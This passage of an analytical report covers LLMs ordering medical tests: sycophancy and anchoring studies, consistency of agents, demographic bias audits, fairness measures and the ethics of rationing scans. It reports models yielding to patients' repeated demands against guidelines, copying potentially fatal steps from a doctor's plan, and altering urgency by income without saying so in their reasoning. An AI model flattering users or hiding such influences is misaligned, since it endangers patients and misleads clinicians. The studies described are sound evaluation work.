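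### Giving way to the user

A model may also recommend an unneeded test because the user insists on it. This is a form of sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 19 models available in October 2025. Each model played an emergency doctor, and its instructions included the relevant guideline. Another LLM played a patient who wanted something the guideline advised against and kept asking for it over ten exchanges, whatever the doctor replied.

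| Request | Simulated visits in which the model gave way | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| CT scan for a migraine-type headache | 44.0% | 39.6% to 48.5% |
| Antibiotics for viral sinusitis | 37.9% | 33.7% to 42.3% |
| Opioids for new back pain | 27.2% | 23.4% to 31.3% |

The models gave in most often to the request for the scan, whose harms are the least visible, and least often to the request for opioids, whose dangers are well known. This may be because models treat an unneeded scan as nearly harmless, but three requests are too few to establish that, since opioids differ from scans in other ways. For example, developers have probably trained models to be especially careful about addictive drugs.

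The patient's choice of argument made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried five tactics, including fear of a brain tumour, stories about friends and references to supposed studies, and the models gave way in between 35.1% and 39.3% of visits under each. Differences between models were far larger. Two never gave way, seven did so in fewer than 10% of visits, and six in more than half. Neither a model's size nor its age consistently predicted how often it gave way.

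These rates probably overstate how often a model would agree to a scan in a clinic, since few patients ask ten times. The experiment also had no patients who asked once and accepted the answer, so it cannot show how many of the scans the pressure itself caused. Still, the models had been given the guideline, and the result suggests that a model's good performance on a single written question is a poor guide to how it responds to a determined patient.

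The models in Aran and colleagues' study produced expensive plans while working from written notes, with nobody arguing with them, so pressure can't explain that excess, though it would add to it. Pressure can also lead to under-ordering, as when the health chatbots in *SIM-UT* recognised an emergency and then backed down.

Doctors can also influence models without insisting. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, some at several reasoning settings, on 61 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model first worked on a case alone, then saw it again with an expert's possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. The models' next steps included at least three of the expert's in 20.3% of runs before they saw the expert's list and in 53.8% afterwards.

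When the models saw an expert's list that contained the correct diagnosis, they included that diagnosis in their own lists more often, by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Some of this gain was copying. The researchers also wrote lists as if from a doctor who had not thought of the right disease. After seeing these, the models included the correct diagnosis less often, by 5.4 points on average. The drop was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and 1.7 to 4.4 points for GPT-5 at its higher reasoning settings.

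The misleading lists also contained next steps that could delay or misdirect the search for a diagnosis. GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the steps that clinicians rated as potentially fatal, while Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting repeated 11.1%. If a doctor describes a plan before asking an AI for a second opinion, the AI may therefore repeat that plan.

Lopez and colleagues found two remedies. Telling the model that the doctor was unsure recovered much of the lost accuracy in the three models they tried. Running each case 20 times and keeping only the steps that appeared in more than half of the runs cut the average repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3%. This filter could also remove a useful test that a model suggests only occasionally.

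Of the proposed causes, yielding to the doctor has the most direct support, because Lopez and colleagues kept the case the same and changed only the doctor's input. But their experiment measured whether models adopted a doctor's ideas, not whether doctors' input makes models order more or fewer tests overall.

### How health systems pay for care

Much of American medicine is fee-for-service, meaning a clinic earns money for each visit, test and procedure. Suppose an AI assistant saves a clinic $20 of staff time per visit and suggests $100 of extra tests, which cost the clinic $70. The clinic is $50 better off and the insurer pays $100 more. If the clinic instead received a fixed yearly sum for each patient, the same assistant would leave it $50 worse off per visit, and the clinic would have a reason to suppress the suggestions, including the useful ones.

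Kocher, Zhao and Duffy, in *Thinking About the Impact of AI on U.S. Health Care Costs*, expect the first situation to prevail, with AI probably raising total spending in the short to medium term even as it improves access and quality. Their argument is a thought exercise that assumes fee-for-service remains dominant and a few large hospital groups and insurers keep their hold on the market. Kocher, a partner at the investment firm Venrock, argued in Axios' *How AI is making health care even less affordable* (2026) that the system is already very efficient at producing billable care and that AI makes any system more efficient.

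Other researchers see a large opportunity to save money. Sahni, O'Gorman and colleagues (2026) examine these savings in *The Value Opportunity from Artificial Intelligence in U.S. Health Care Spending*, published in the same journal, *NEJM Catalyst*. In the team's best-known earlier estimate, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Healthcare Spending*, Sahni, Stein and colleagues (2023) calculated that wider adoption of AI could save 5% to 10% of US health spending, or $200 billion to $360 billion a year in 2019 dollars. The economist David Cutler is a co-author of both papers.

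The 2023 figure is based on the assumption that hospitals, doctors' groups and insurers would adopt particular uses of existing technology within five years, with no loss of quality or access. It excludes generative AI, which includes LLMs, so it provides very little evidence about whether LLMs will order too many tests. The chapter version, *The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending*, also lists misaligned incentives among the obstacles to adoption.

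The 2023 estimate is compatible with Kocher and colleagues' forecast, because the estimate covers what AI could save if organisations used it to save money, while the forecast covers what organisations will do when saving money lowers their income. The forecast seems the better prediction, at least while organisations are paid as they are now. Pearson (2026), who runs the Peterson Health Technology Institute, reports that the institute has assessed more than 60 digital health technologies and found that greater efficiency does not automatically lower costs.

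In *A critical look at what initiatives can control US health care spending*, Levin-Scherz (2026) discusses a September 2026 *JAMA* article by Sahni and others in which AI accounts for more than 60% of the maximum possible savings. He objects that providers currently use AI to justify higher bills and may keep any administrative savings for themselves. He also expects AI to find disease earlier, which he counts as a cost.

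Most of the evidence so far concerns billing rather than tests. *The barriers to realizing AI's promise in health care* (Owens, 2026) cites a report from Pearson's institute, which found that the uses of AI that fit fee-for-service have spread fastest and are mostly administrative. Money also can't explain why the models in Aran and colleagues' study wrote such expensive plans, since nobody earned anything from the tests they recommended. Money better explains why a hospital might keep a tool that over-orders, or never ask its supplier for one that orders fewer tests.

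Changing how insurers pay would not be an easy fix. The institute's report warns that paying for AI each time someone uses it would probably increase spending greatly. Fixed payments per patient remove the reward for volume, but the report argues that they give clinics too little reason to invest in clinical AI. It considers payment for good outcomes more promising, but concludes that no single method suits every use.

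## Do AI tools order the same tests for like patients?

An AI system can order about the right number of tests overall but give them to the wrong patients. A system is consistent if it gives the same answer each time it receives the same case. It is fair if differences in testing follow differences in medical need. A system that refuses scans to everyone from a poor district is consistent but unfair. One that orders scans at random favours no group, but it can order different tests for two patients with identical symptoms.

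### Running the same case again

Consistency is easier to measure than fairness, because researchers can rerun a case without first agreeing on the right answer. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) reran 50 tasks from MedAgentBench, a public benchmark built on anonymised patient records. They tested AI agents, which are LLMs that act inside a record system instead of only answering questions. The tasks include recording a blood pressure, requesting a referral, replacing potassium if the last level was low, and repeating a test if the last result was over a year old.

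The researchers ran each task five times with identical inputs. They used two small models that a hospital could run on its own computers, each at two settings of "temperature", which controls how much randomness goes into the model's choice of words, for a total of 1,000 runs. The table covers the tasks in which the agent placed at least one "order", meaning anything it tried to write into the record.

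| | Qwen3-4B, low temperature | Qwen3-4B, higher | Llama-3.1-8B, low temperature | Llama-3.1-8B, higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with at least one order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order placed in some runs but not others | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
| Pass or fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

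The last row shows what a benchmark normally reports, and it misses much of the variation. Qwen's orders changed in 10 tasks at the higher temperature, but its verdict never did. Different kinds of failure all get the same mark. In one task, one run of Llama ordered a gram of magnesium and another recorded an observation instead. In each of three referral tasks, Qwen placed the referral in four runs out of five and failed to place it in the fifth because it made a formatting error and then repeated it.

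In 38 tasks across both models and temperatures, the agent's orders changed between runs but the verdict stayed the same. The agent failed all five runs in 36 of these tasks, and in the other two only the wording of a label differed. At the higher temperature, for example, Llama's orders varied in all 15 laboratory-ordering tasks where it ordered anything, but it never passed any of them. The study therefore shows that weak agents vary their orders when they fail, not that an agent which reliably completes a task keeps changing what it orders. Bellibatlu and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger model might not show this variation.

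Setting the temperature to zero should remove the randomness, and it did when the server handled one request at a time. When other requests arrived at the same moment, as they would in a busy hospital, 4 of 12 combinations of model, settings and prompt produced more than one answer. The check found differences only in the text and did not involve placing orders.

The same group tested a larger commercial model in *Instability Floors* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026), though the decisions they scored did not include test orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 worked through 16 invented cases ten times each. Two runs of the same case disagreed on a given decision 8.7% of the time on average, ranging from 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care to 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. Across six models, the average ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. Most of the disagreement came from a few borderline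 decisions, and taking the majority answer of five runs reduced disagreement by 39%.

A repeatable answer isn't necessarily correct. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* compared cases that ChatGPT-4 diagnosed correctly with cases it got wrong, and for four of five prompts found no significant difference in how repeatable its answers were. A doctor who asks the same question three times and gets the same reply has therefore learned little about whether the reply is right.

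### Telling bias from noise

Researchers usually test fairness by giving a model the same case twice, changing only the patient's race, sex or income, and counting how often the answer changes. That count includes answers that would have changed anyway, because models don't always answer the same case the same way. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, cite their earlier audit of emergency triage, in which changing the patient's sex changed between 9.9% and 43.8% of answers, depending on the model. Some of the models in *Instability Floors* changed their answers more than 9.9% of the time when nothing about the patient had changed.

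Subtracting the noise is harder than it sounds. Suppose a model orders a CT scan in 40% of runs when the case describes a rich patient and in 30% when it describes a poor one. If a researcher compares one run of each, the answers differ with probability

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 46%

But two runs for the rich patient would differ 48% of the time anyway, and two runs for the poor patient 42% of the time, an average of 45%. The ten-point gap adds only one percentage point to the share of changed answers. Bellibatlu and colleagues show that for yes-or-no decisions in general, the increase equals the square of the gap, here 0.1² = 0.01. An audit that only counts changed answers could therefore miss a serious bias.

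The direction of the changes is much more informative. Out of 100 such pairs, only the rich patient gets the scan in 28 pairs, and only the poor patient gets it in 18. This imbalance is easy to detect with enough cases.

### Same symptoms, different patient

The best-known audit compared how often models recommended care to each group, so it could detect whether a group was recommended more or less care than others. Omar, Soffer and colleagues published it in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?*, they gave nine LLMs 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical details, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. TechTarget's *Understanding GenAI's sociodemographic bias in healthcare* adds that half of the cases were real and half synthetic. In each case, 31 versions gave the patient a social identity and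 one served as a control.

The models recommended CT or MRI scans more often for patients described as high-income, and more often recommended no further testing for those described as low-income. They also directed patients described as Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessment more often. For some LGBTQIA+ groups, they recommended a mental health assessment about six to seven times as often as doctors would consider justified. The review *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* notes that these patterns appeared in all nine models.

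Random variation is an unlikely explanation, because the researchers ran 100 of the cases five times and found no significant difference between repetitions. How much the imaging gap matters is less clear, since neither Mount Sinai nor TechTarget gives its size, and with 1.7 million answers even a tiny gap could be statistically significant. The gap also doesn't show which patients received the right care. Since models often add needless tests, they may have ordered too many scans for rich patients, too few for poor patients, or both.

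Later studies used the same method on other models and complaints, and the results for tests don't line up:

- Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, retested GPT-5 on 500 emergency cases. It showed no improvement on GPT-4o and recommended less advanced testing for several historically marginalised groups.
- Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology*, asked ten models about 100 bowel and stomach cases, including whether the patient needed more tests or an endoscopy. The differences they emphasise were in mental health referral.
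- Tessler, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Sociodemographic bias in LLMs' clinical decision-making for dizziness*, collected about two million answers from 12 models. Describing the patient as low-income *raised* recommendations for brain imaging by 4.0 percentage points compared with giving no description (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 5.8).

The dizziness result seems to contradict the original finding, though the first audit mainly compared rich patients with poor ones, not labelled patients with unlabelled ones. The results for mental health referral reverse more clearly. Describing a patient as a Black transgender woman raised the odds of referral by half in the stomach and bowel cases but lowered referrals by 12.2 percentage points in the dizziness cases. A fixed prejudice for or against a group would not produce that pattern. The effect of a label seems to depend on the complaint,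 so an audit in one specialty isn't enough to approve a model for use in another.

Tessler and colleagues also found that the differences shrank when the case contained clearer diagnostic information. This may explain why results on exam-style tests look more encouraging, since exam questions usually include the deciding details that a patient's first description of dizziness often lacks. In *FairMedQA* (2025), GPT-5's accuracy differed by only 3 percentage points between demographic groups, compared with more than 19 for the worst model.

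### Newer models

The evidence on race and sex in newer models is fairly reassuring. Young and Matthews tested 17 models on pain treatment, and none of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel remained significant after correction for multiple testing. They could set narrow limits on any differences in pain ratings but much wider limits on differences in opioid prescribing, and they did not study medical tests. *Demographic prompt cues shift clinical recommendations in multimodal large language models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on dental X-rays with different race and sex labels. The labels shifted recommendations by at most about 6% of one step on the rating scale.

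In both studies, the choice of model affected the results more than the patient's race or sex did. In Young and Matthews' panel, the same white male patient received the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and its settings. The three dental models agreed on the main diagnosis only slightly more often than chance. Two identical patients could therefore receive different care because their hospitals bought different software, and an audit of either product alone would not reveal the difference.

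Income may have a more persistent effect. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026) found that GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash all changed the urgency they assigned to identical symptoms when the prompt included the patient's socioeconomic status. Gemini Flash also did so when given only a ZIP code. These factors rarely appeared in the models' stated reasoning, and directly instructing the models to avoid bias did not remove it. Among Chinese models, ERNIE Bot requested slightly more tests for wealthier patients, and *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that income and insurance were among the main sources of bias in clinical answers from Baichuan, Qwen and Ernie.

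Some differences by income could be defensible, since a patient who can't easily come back next week may have a better case for a test today. The triage paper describes the shift it found as protective and attributes it to the models' assumptions about access to care. But a doctor can ask whether the patient is able to return, while these models apparently inferred it from social status.

### When records hide illness

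Bias can also enter a system that never receives a patient's race or income. The classic example is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra support with complex conditions. Places were limited, so the algorithm was meant to find the patients with the greatest need, but it predicted each patient's future health spending instead.

In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues showed why it was a mistake to use predicted spending as a measure of medical need. As *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* explains, white patients had better access to care and so had higher costs than equally sick Black patients. The algorithm could predict spending accurately and still rank a Black patient below a white patient who was no sicker. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected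 for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%, figures that *Ethical Issues of Digital Twins for Personalized Health Care Service* also cites. The fix was to predict a more direct measure of medical need.

A similar error can affect tests. Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, point out that developers often treat untested patients as if they did not have the disease. If doctors test one group less than another with the same risk, the less-tested group looks healthier in the data.

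Suppose two groups of 10,000 people each have a disease rate of 4%, so 400 people in each are ill. Doctors test everyone in the first group but only a random half of the second, and the test makes no errors. The records then show 400 cases in the first group and 200 in the second, and an AI system trained on them estimates the risks at 4% and 2%. If it recommends a test whenever the risk is above 3.5%, the threshold in the earlier example after including the test's price, it tests everyone in the first group and nobody in the second, where all 400 sick people go undetected.

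This system consistently applies the same threshold to everyone, and it would look accurate to anyone who checked it against the records. If its developers later retrained it on new data, the second group would appear to have almost no disease, because nobody had looked for it. A real system estimates risk from many facts about each person, so the error would rarely be this complete, but it would be in the same direction.

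Counting only people who had the test would reveal the problem here, because 200 of the 5,000 tested members of the second group were ill, which matches the true rate of 4%. In practice, though, doctors tend to test people who already seem ill. If the tested half had included 300 of the 400 sick people, the rate would have been 3% in the records and 6% among tested patients, with the true 4% in between. A more reliable check is to test a random sample of the people the system would skip. A sample of 500 should include about 20 cases if the true rate is 4%, but only about 10 if it is 2%.

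### Measures of fairness that conflict

Those two groups had the same true risk, so a correct system would have treated them alike. When true risks differ, even a system with perfect information can't make the groups equal in every respect. There are at least three things an auditor might want to equalise:

- the testing rate, which is the share of the group that gets the test
- the missed-disease rate, which is the share of the group's sick people who do not get it
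- the yield, which is the share of tests that find disease.

If the test itself makes no errors, these are linked by

testing rate × yield = disease rate × (1 − missed-disease rate)

because both sides equal the number of cases found per person in the group. If all three measures were the same in two groups, the disease rates would have to be the same as well. The only exception is a system that finds no disease in either group.

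Suppose people with warning signs have a 10% chance of disease and people without them have a 1% chance. Group A has 600 people with warning signs and 400 without, so 64 are ill. Group B has 200 with warning signs and 800 without, so 28 are ill. The hospital can do 800 tests, and within each group it tests people with warning signs first.

| What the hospital equalises | Testing rate, A and B | Missed-disease rate, A and B | Yield, A and B | Cases found |
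|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing rate | 40% and 40% | 38% and 21% | 10% and 5.5% | 62 |
| Missed-disease rate | 48% and 32% | 24% and 24% | 10% and 6.7% | about 70 |
| Yield | 60% and 20% | 6% and 29% | 10% and 10% | 80 |

Testing both groups at the same rate finds the fewest cases. The hospital tests 200 people in group B who have a 1% chance of disease, while 200 people in group A with a 10% chance go untested. Equalising yield means testing everyone with warning signs and nobody else. This finds the most disease and comes closest to fairness by medical need, because two people with the same risk are treated the same way whichever group they belong to.

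However, that policy misses 29% of the sick people in group B and only 6% of those in group A, because more of group B's disease occurs without warning signs. Whether this is unfair depends partly on where the list of signs came from. If researchers drew it up by studying group A, group B may have warning signs of its own that nobody has recorded, and better research could close much of the gap. If the disease really is harder to spot in group B, closing the gap with the same 800 tests means finding about ten fewer cases overall, and whether to accept that is an ethical question.

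Equal yield is also a less reliable sign of equal treatment than the table suggests. Suppose 100 of the 600 people with warning signs in group A had a 30% risk instead of 10%. If the hospital still tested everyone with warning signs, the yield would be 13% in group A and 10% in group B under the same rule. An auditor who saw only those yields might wrongly conclude that the hospital required stronger evidence before testing people in group A. To check, the auditor would have to compare people near the cut-off, where the decision to test could have gone either way.

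## Who should set the rule for sharing out tests, and on what principle?

Medical evidence can show that a scan would give one patient an average of six extra months of healthy life and another patient two, but it can't show that the first patient should get the scan. Whoever sets the rule for sharing out tests has to decide how much a health gain is worth, whether it counts for more in some people than in others, and who goes without. In *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions*, Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) argue that "medical need" can't settle these questions: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation."

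Their historical examples show why. In the 1940s, when penicillin was new and scarce, an expert committee gave it to American soldiers before civilians, partly according to how soon each man could return to duty. In the 1960s, committees in Seattle chose who got dialysis partly by social worth, favouring parents and churchgoers. The committees in both cases considered medical facts such as prognosis, but they could not decide from those facts whether to aim at winning a war, rewarding good citizens or saving the most lives.

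### Ten slots and twenty patients

Suppose a hospital has ten scanner slots and twenty patients who could benefit. Ten are 30 years old and have a slow disease that will probably kill them at about 50. A scan would give each of them 0.5 QALY on average. The other ten are 75, severely ill and likely to live about another year, and a scan would give each of them 0.2 QALY. Two of these older patients could die this week.

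| Principle | Slots for younger patients | Slots for older patients | Total expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most health | 10 | 0 | 5.0 QALYs |
| Worst off now | 0 | 10 | 2.0 QALYs |
| Worst off over a whole life | 10 | 0 | 5.0 QALYs |
| Equal chances (a lottery) | 5 on average | 5 on average | 3.5 QALYs |
| Rescue first, then most health | 8 | 2 | 4.4 QALYs |

Since every slot costs the same, the first row also gives the most health per pound. *Lifetime QALY prioritarianism in priority setting* calls this the greater benefit principle and notes that it has wide public support. Badano (2017), in *If You're a Rawlsian, How Come You're So Close to Utilitarianism*, objects that such calculations disregard the separateness of persons. A higher total does not compensate the older patients, who lose everything. A defender can answer that ten people will miss out under any rule, and that this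 one minimises the health lost. That answer is fairly good when different people lose out each time, but much weaker when the same group always does.

Giving priority to the worst off could favour either group, because the older patients are sicker today but the younger ones will have had far less life. Persad and colleagues accept favouring people who have had less life as one consideration among several, but on its own it would put infants ahead of 20-year-olds, which they think is wrong. They reject putting the sickest first, because that rule applies even when treatment can achieve very little. In this example, following it gives up 3 QALYs. Severity can still be one factor, though medical tests can't determine how much weight it should get. If a gain to a severely ill person counted for more than 2.5 times the same gain to someone else, the older patients would come first. Below that,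 the younger ones would.

A lottery gives all twenty patients a 50% chance. Persad and colleagues object that it ignores the difference between someone who could gain 40 years and someone who could gain four months. It works much better among patients who are nearly alike, where tiny differences would otherwise decide who gets care. *Lottery or Triage?* describes a widely cited set of COVID-19 recommendations that proposed random choice among patients with similar prognoses. The same reasoning applies to AI risk scores. If software puts one patient's risk at 3.1% and another's at 3.0%, the gap is probably smaller than the software's margin of error, and drawing lots would be fairer than following the ranking. Persad and colleagues also point out that taking patients in order of arrival, which may look like a lottery, favours people who are well informed, travel quickly and don't have to arrange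 childcare.

The rule of rescue puts people in immediate danger first and doesn't cover the other eight slots. Persad and colleagues treat it as a form of sickest-first and object that urgency is not the same as need, since a patient who is getting worse slowly may end up worse off than the one rescued today. This objection is strongest for organs, because a spare one may never become available. It is weaker for scans that can be postponed. Rescuing the two older patients loses 0.6 QALY if the two younger patients they displace never get a scan, but almost nothing if those patients get one tomorrow. When requests exceed slots every day, as in the earlier example of a growing backlog, the displaced patients may never get a scan, so the objection applies to scans too.

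Persad and colleagues conclude that no single principle is enough. Their "complete lives system" favours younger people who have not yet lived a full life, but it also uses prognosis, the number of lives saved, lotteries and, in some emergencies, a person's usefulness in saving others. It would probably give most of the slots here to the younger group. *How to Fairly Allocate Scarce Medical Resources* notes that other ethicists dispute their positions in many ways.

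Doctors' own codes also mix principles. *Allocating limited health care resources* (2022), part of the American Medical Association's ethics code, gives first priority to patients whom treatment would save from premature death or extremely poor outcomes, then to those whose quality of life would change most. Where patients do not differ substantially, doctors should use an objective and transparent mechanism to choose among them. The code forbids considering patients' social worth or past use of resources. Applying it to the twenty patients still requires deciding whether death at 76 is premature.

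### What England pays for a year of health

England publishes the cost-effectiveness threshold that NICE applies to new treatments. On 1 April 2026 it rose from £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY to £25,000 to £35,000. The government had announced the rise in December 2025, and NICE says no government had changed the core threshold since the institute began 26 years ago. NICE's committees can go above the range, and for ultra-rare diseases the limits are £100,000 to £300,000. Even England's system doesn't simply maximise health, because a QALY for a patient with an ultra-rare disease can count for up to about ten times as much as another patient's.

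The new range covers only medicines and other products that go through a technology appraisal. NICE is still waiting to hear whether the government will extend it to the rest of its guidance, including clinical guidelines and most digital products. Extending it could change who gets tested. In the earlier example of a £250 test, testing is worthwhile when the chance of disease is above 4.1% at a threshold of £20,000, or above 3.5% at £25,000. A patient with a 3.8% chance would therefore get the test only at the £25,000 threshold.

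Ministers now have the power to set NICE's threshold. In the UK government's *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the Department of Health calls the threshold "a matter of public policy" for elected politicians to decide. Of the 203 people and organisations that answered its consultation, 76% opposed letting NICE adopt a minister's change without consulting on it. The government went ahead anyway, arguing that NICE could not meaningfully consult on a decision that was not its own.

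A higher threshold helps patients who need new medicines, at the expense of other patients unless the health service gets more money. BMJ Group (2026) reports an analysis of the UK–US trade deal that included the threshold rise. It estimates that the whole deal, which also cuts the rebates that drug companies pay, will divert about £45 billion from other care by 2036 and cause 229,000 extra deaths, or roughly one for every £195,000. *Will the UK–US pharmaceuticals deal really cause 229,000 excess deaths?* replies that this figure depends on a contested estimate of what the health service gives up when money is moved, and is subject to all of that estimate's uncertainty. *15,000 patients per year could benefit from higher NICE thresholds, manufacturers say* (Marshall, 2026) reports the drug industry's estimate of the gains. The direction of the trade-off is much more certain than its size.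 The patients who gain are also easier to identify, because nobody can name those who lose a scan or a nurse's visit when a budget shrinks.

### Do QALYs disadvantage disabled people?

Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a quality score, where 0 stands for death and 1 for full health. NICE prefers a questionnaire called EQ-5D, in which patients rate their mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety or depression. Members of the public, most of whom have never lived with the conditions, then judge how bad each combination of answers would be. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes one method, which is to ask people how much time in good health they would accept in place of a longer time in poor health. Someone who thinks six healthy years are as good as ten years with a disability gives that disability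 a score of 0.6.

Suppose a test could lead to treatment that gives either of two people ten more years of life. A person in full health would gain 10 QALYs, but a person with that disability would gain only 6, because the treatment does not remove the disability. A rule that maximises QALYs would favour the first person, even if the second values life just as much.

NICE's defenders can reply that it doesn't choose between individuals. A committee decides whether to approve a medicine for everyone with a certain disease, so the decision is the same for disabled and non-disabled patients. This is a good reply for common diseases, but it doesn't help people whose disease causes their disability, since treatments that extend their lives still produce fewer QALYs. It also doesn't apply to an AI system that estimates QALYs one patient at a time, which would directly rank disabled patients lower.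 A designer could avoid this by giving an extra year of life the same value whoever lives it.

NICE changed its quality-of-life scores in 2026. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, writes for the drug industry's trade body that the new scores could restrict access to medicines that improve life without extending it. That would happen if the new scores for poor health are higher than the old ones. Relieving poor health would then produce fewer QALYs, but extending a disabled person's life would produce more, which would soften the objection that QALYs undervalue disabled people's lives.

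### Agreeing on a process

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin developed a framework, accountability for reasonableness, for making decisions when people keep disagreeing about principles. It grew out of American managed care, in which insurers limit what doctors can order. According to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, the framework assumes that people can agree on a fair process more easily than on a principle. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions* sets out the framework's four conditions, and the last column of the table applies them to an AI system that recommends or ranks tests.

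| Condition | What it requires | What an AI system would need |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant | Evidence of which facts about a patient change its advice |
| Publicity | Public access to decisions and the reasons for them | Published cut-offs, prices and instructions, updated with every new version |
| Appeals | A way to challenge and revise decisions | A record of the tests it considered and left out, and a person who can overrule it |
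| Enforcement | Someone who makes sure the other conditions hold | An outside body that can inspect its records and suspend it |

To check relevance, a hospital would have to run its own audit, changing one fact at a time to see whether the advice changes. It can't rely on the model's explanations, which may leave out what changed the advice, as in the triage study described earlier.

Appeals are harder still. A patient whose insurer refuses a scan gets a letter and can contest it, but one whose doctor's AI assistant never mentioned the scan doesn't know there was a decision. Without a record of the tests the AI rejected, patients could appeal only over tests that somebody had already asked for. A successful appeal should also change the rule, so that the next patient doesn't have to make the same appeal.

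Critics doubt that a fair process can do so much. *The ethical canary* points out that people also disagree about what makes a process fair, and that the framework leaves it unclear which reasons count as relevant. A hospital could hold public meetings, publish its reasons, hear appeals and still adopt almost any row of the scanner table. But the framework rules out secret criteria and cut-offs that patients cannot challenge, and an AI system can easily have both without anyone intending it.

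The change to NICE's threshold shows how the framework differs from ordinary politics. The threshold is public and elected ministers answer for it, but BMJ Group reports that the government has not published its assessment of the deal's wider costs. Voters can remove ministers, but they need that assessment to judge whether the ministers' reasons were good.

For AI, the most defensible arrangement is probably to split the decision. Whoever is responsible for the whole budget should decide how much to pay for a health gain, because only they can see what else the money would buy. In England that is the government. Elsewhere it may be an insurer, which needs outside enforcement more because it can profit from refusing to pay. Clinicians and patients, including disabled patients, should help decide which facts are relevant. A developer has no good claim to decide either question, but if nobody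 else does, its product will have answers to both built in.

### The doctor's two duties

Doctors faced this conflict long before AI diagnostic tools existed. Jonsen and Edwards, in *Resource Allocation*, contrast scarcity with the AMA's principle that doctors owe each patient "a full measure of service and devotion." A doctor who saves £250 by skipping a marginally useful test may help a stranger, but the doctor's own patient came for help and did not agree to give up the test.

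A public rule makes the conflict easier to manage. If the health system has decided that a test is worth doing only when the chance of disease is above 3.5%, the doctor can apply that limit to everyone, explain it, and argue for an exception when a patient's case is unusual. Without a public rule, each doctor has to ration alone, and two similar patients may get different tests because one doctor worries more about the budget. When doctors use an AI assistant, the patient and even the doctor may also not know whether its advice is meant to help the patient or save money.

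Should the patient be told that cost shaped the advice? Under the AMA's code, doctors should explain the allocation policy to patients who are denied access to a scarce resource. *Rationing for medicines by health care providers in Indonesia* warns that withholding such information threatens patients' autonomy, especially informed consent. There are reasonable arguments against telling them. It takes time, may worry people about a test that would barely help them, and lets wealthier patients know what to buy privately.

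It still seems right to tell patients when cost changed the advice. A patient who hears "you don't need this test" will take it as a medical judgement. If the real reason was money, the patient won't know to appeal, pay for the test or ask the right question when getting a second opinion. When a test would do the patient more harm than good, its price is irrelevant and needn't be mentioned. A system that calculates thresholds can tell these cases apart by working out its advice with and without the price. In the earlier table of five probabilities, the advice differed only for the patients at 2% and 40%, so only they would need an explanation. An ordinary LLM has no explicit price to remove, so nobody could say with confidence whether cost had influenced its advice.

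### The values models already have

Yu and colleagues showed how easily a model's priorities can change. Their example was a 14-year-old boy who was short but within the normal range, with a borderline growth hormone result and no known cause for his short height. They asked GPT-4 about him from the perspectives of his doctor, his insurer and his parents. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions* (2025), GPT-4 recommended growth hormone as a specialist and gave a scientifically grounded case for refusing it as the insurer.

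This was one illustrative case, and an insurer's doctor and a family's doctor might well disagree in the same way. But people would know who employed each doctor, whereas a company can assign a model the insurer's role in hidden instructions, and the patient will see only a well-argued answer. A model without an assigned role isn't neutral either. Yu and colleagues note that about 40 contractors helped shape the behaviour of InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, by writing and ranking answers.

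Isaac Kohane, one of Yu's co-authors, then tested whether a model could learn someone's priorities from examples. He decided which patient should come first in 200 pairs of simulated cases and compared his choices with those of three models. Harvard Magazine reports that agreement fell when both patients had urgent needs. Showing the models some of his decisions made GPT-4 agree with him more often and Claude less often. The test measured agreement with only one doctor. *Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (2024), the paper on this experiment, argues that triage has no single correct set of values to measure against.

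*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (Chandak, Alkin and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 models with 25 US physicians on 50 dilemmas. Each dilemma offered two medically reasonable choices that favoured different values, such as holding a psychiatric patient against their will or letting them go home. The researchers labelled which of four values each choice served: respect for the patient's wishes (autonomy), the patient's good, avoiding harm, and justice. They then used a regression to estimate how much weight each model or physician gave each value.

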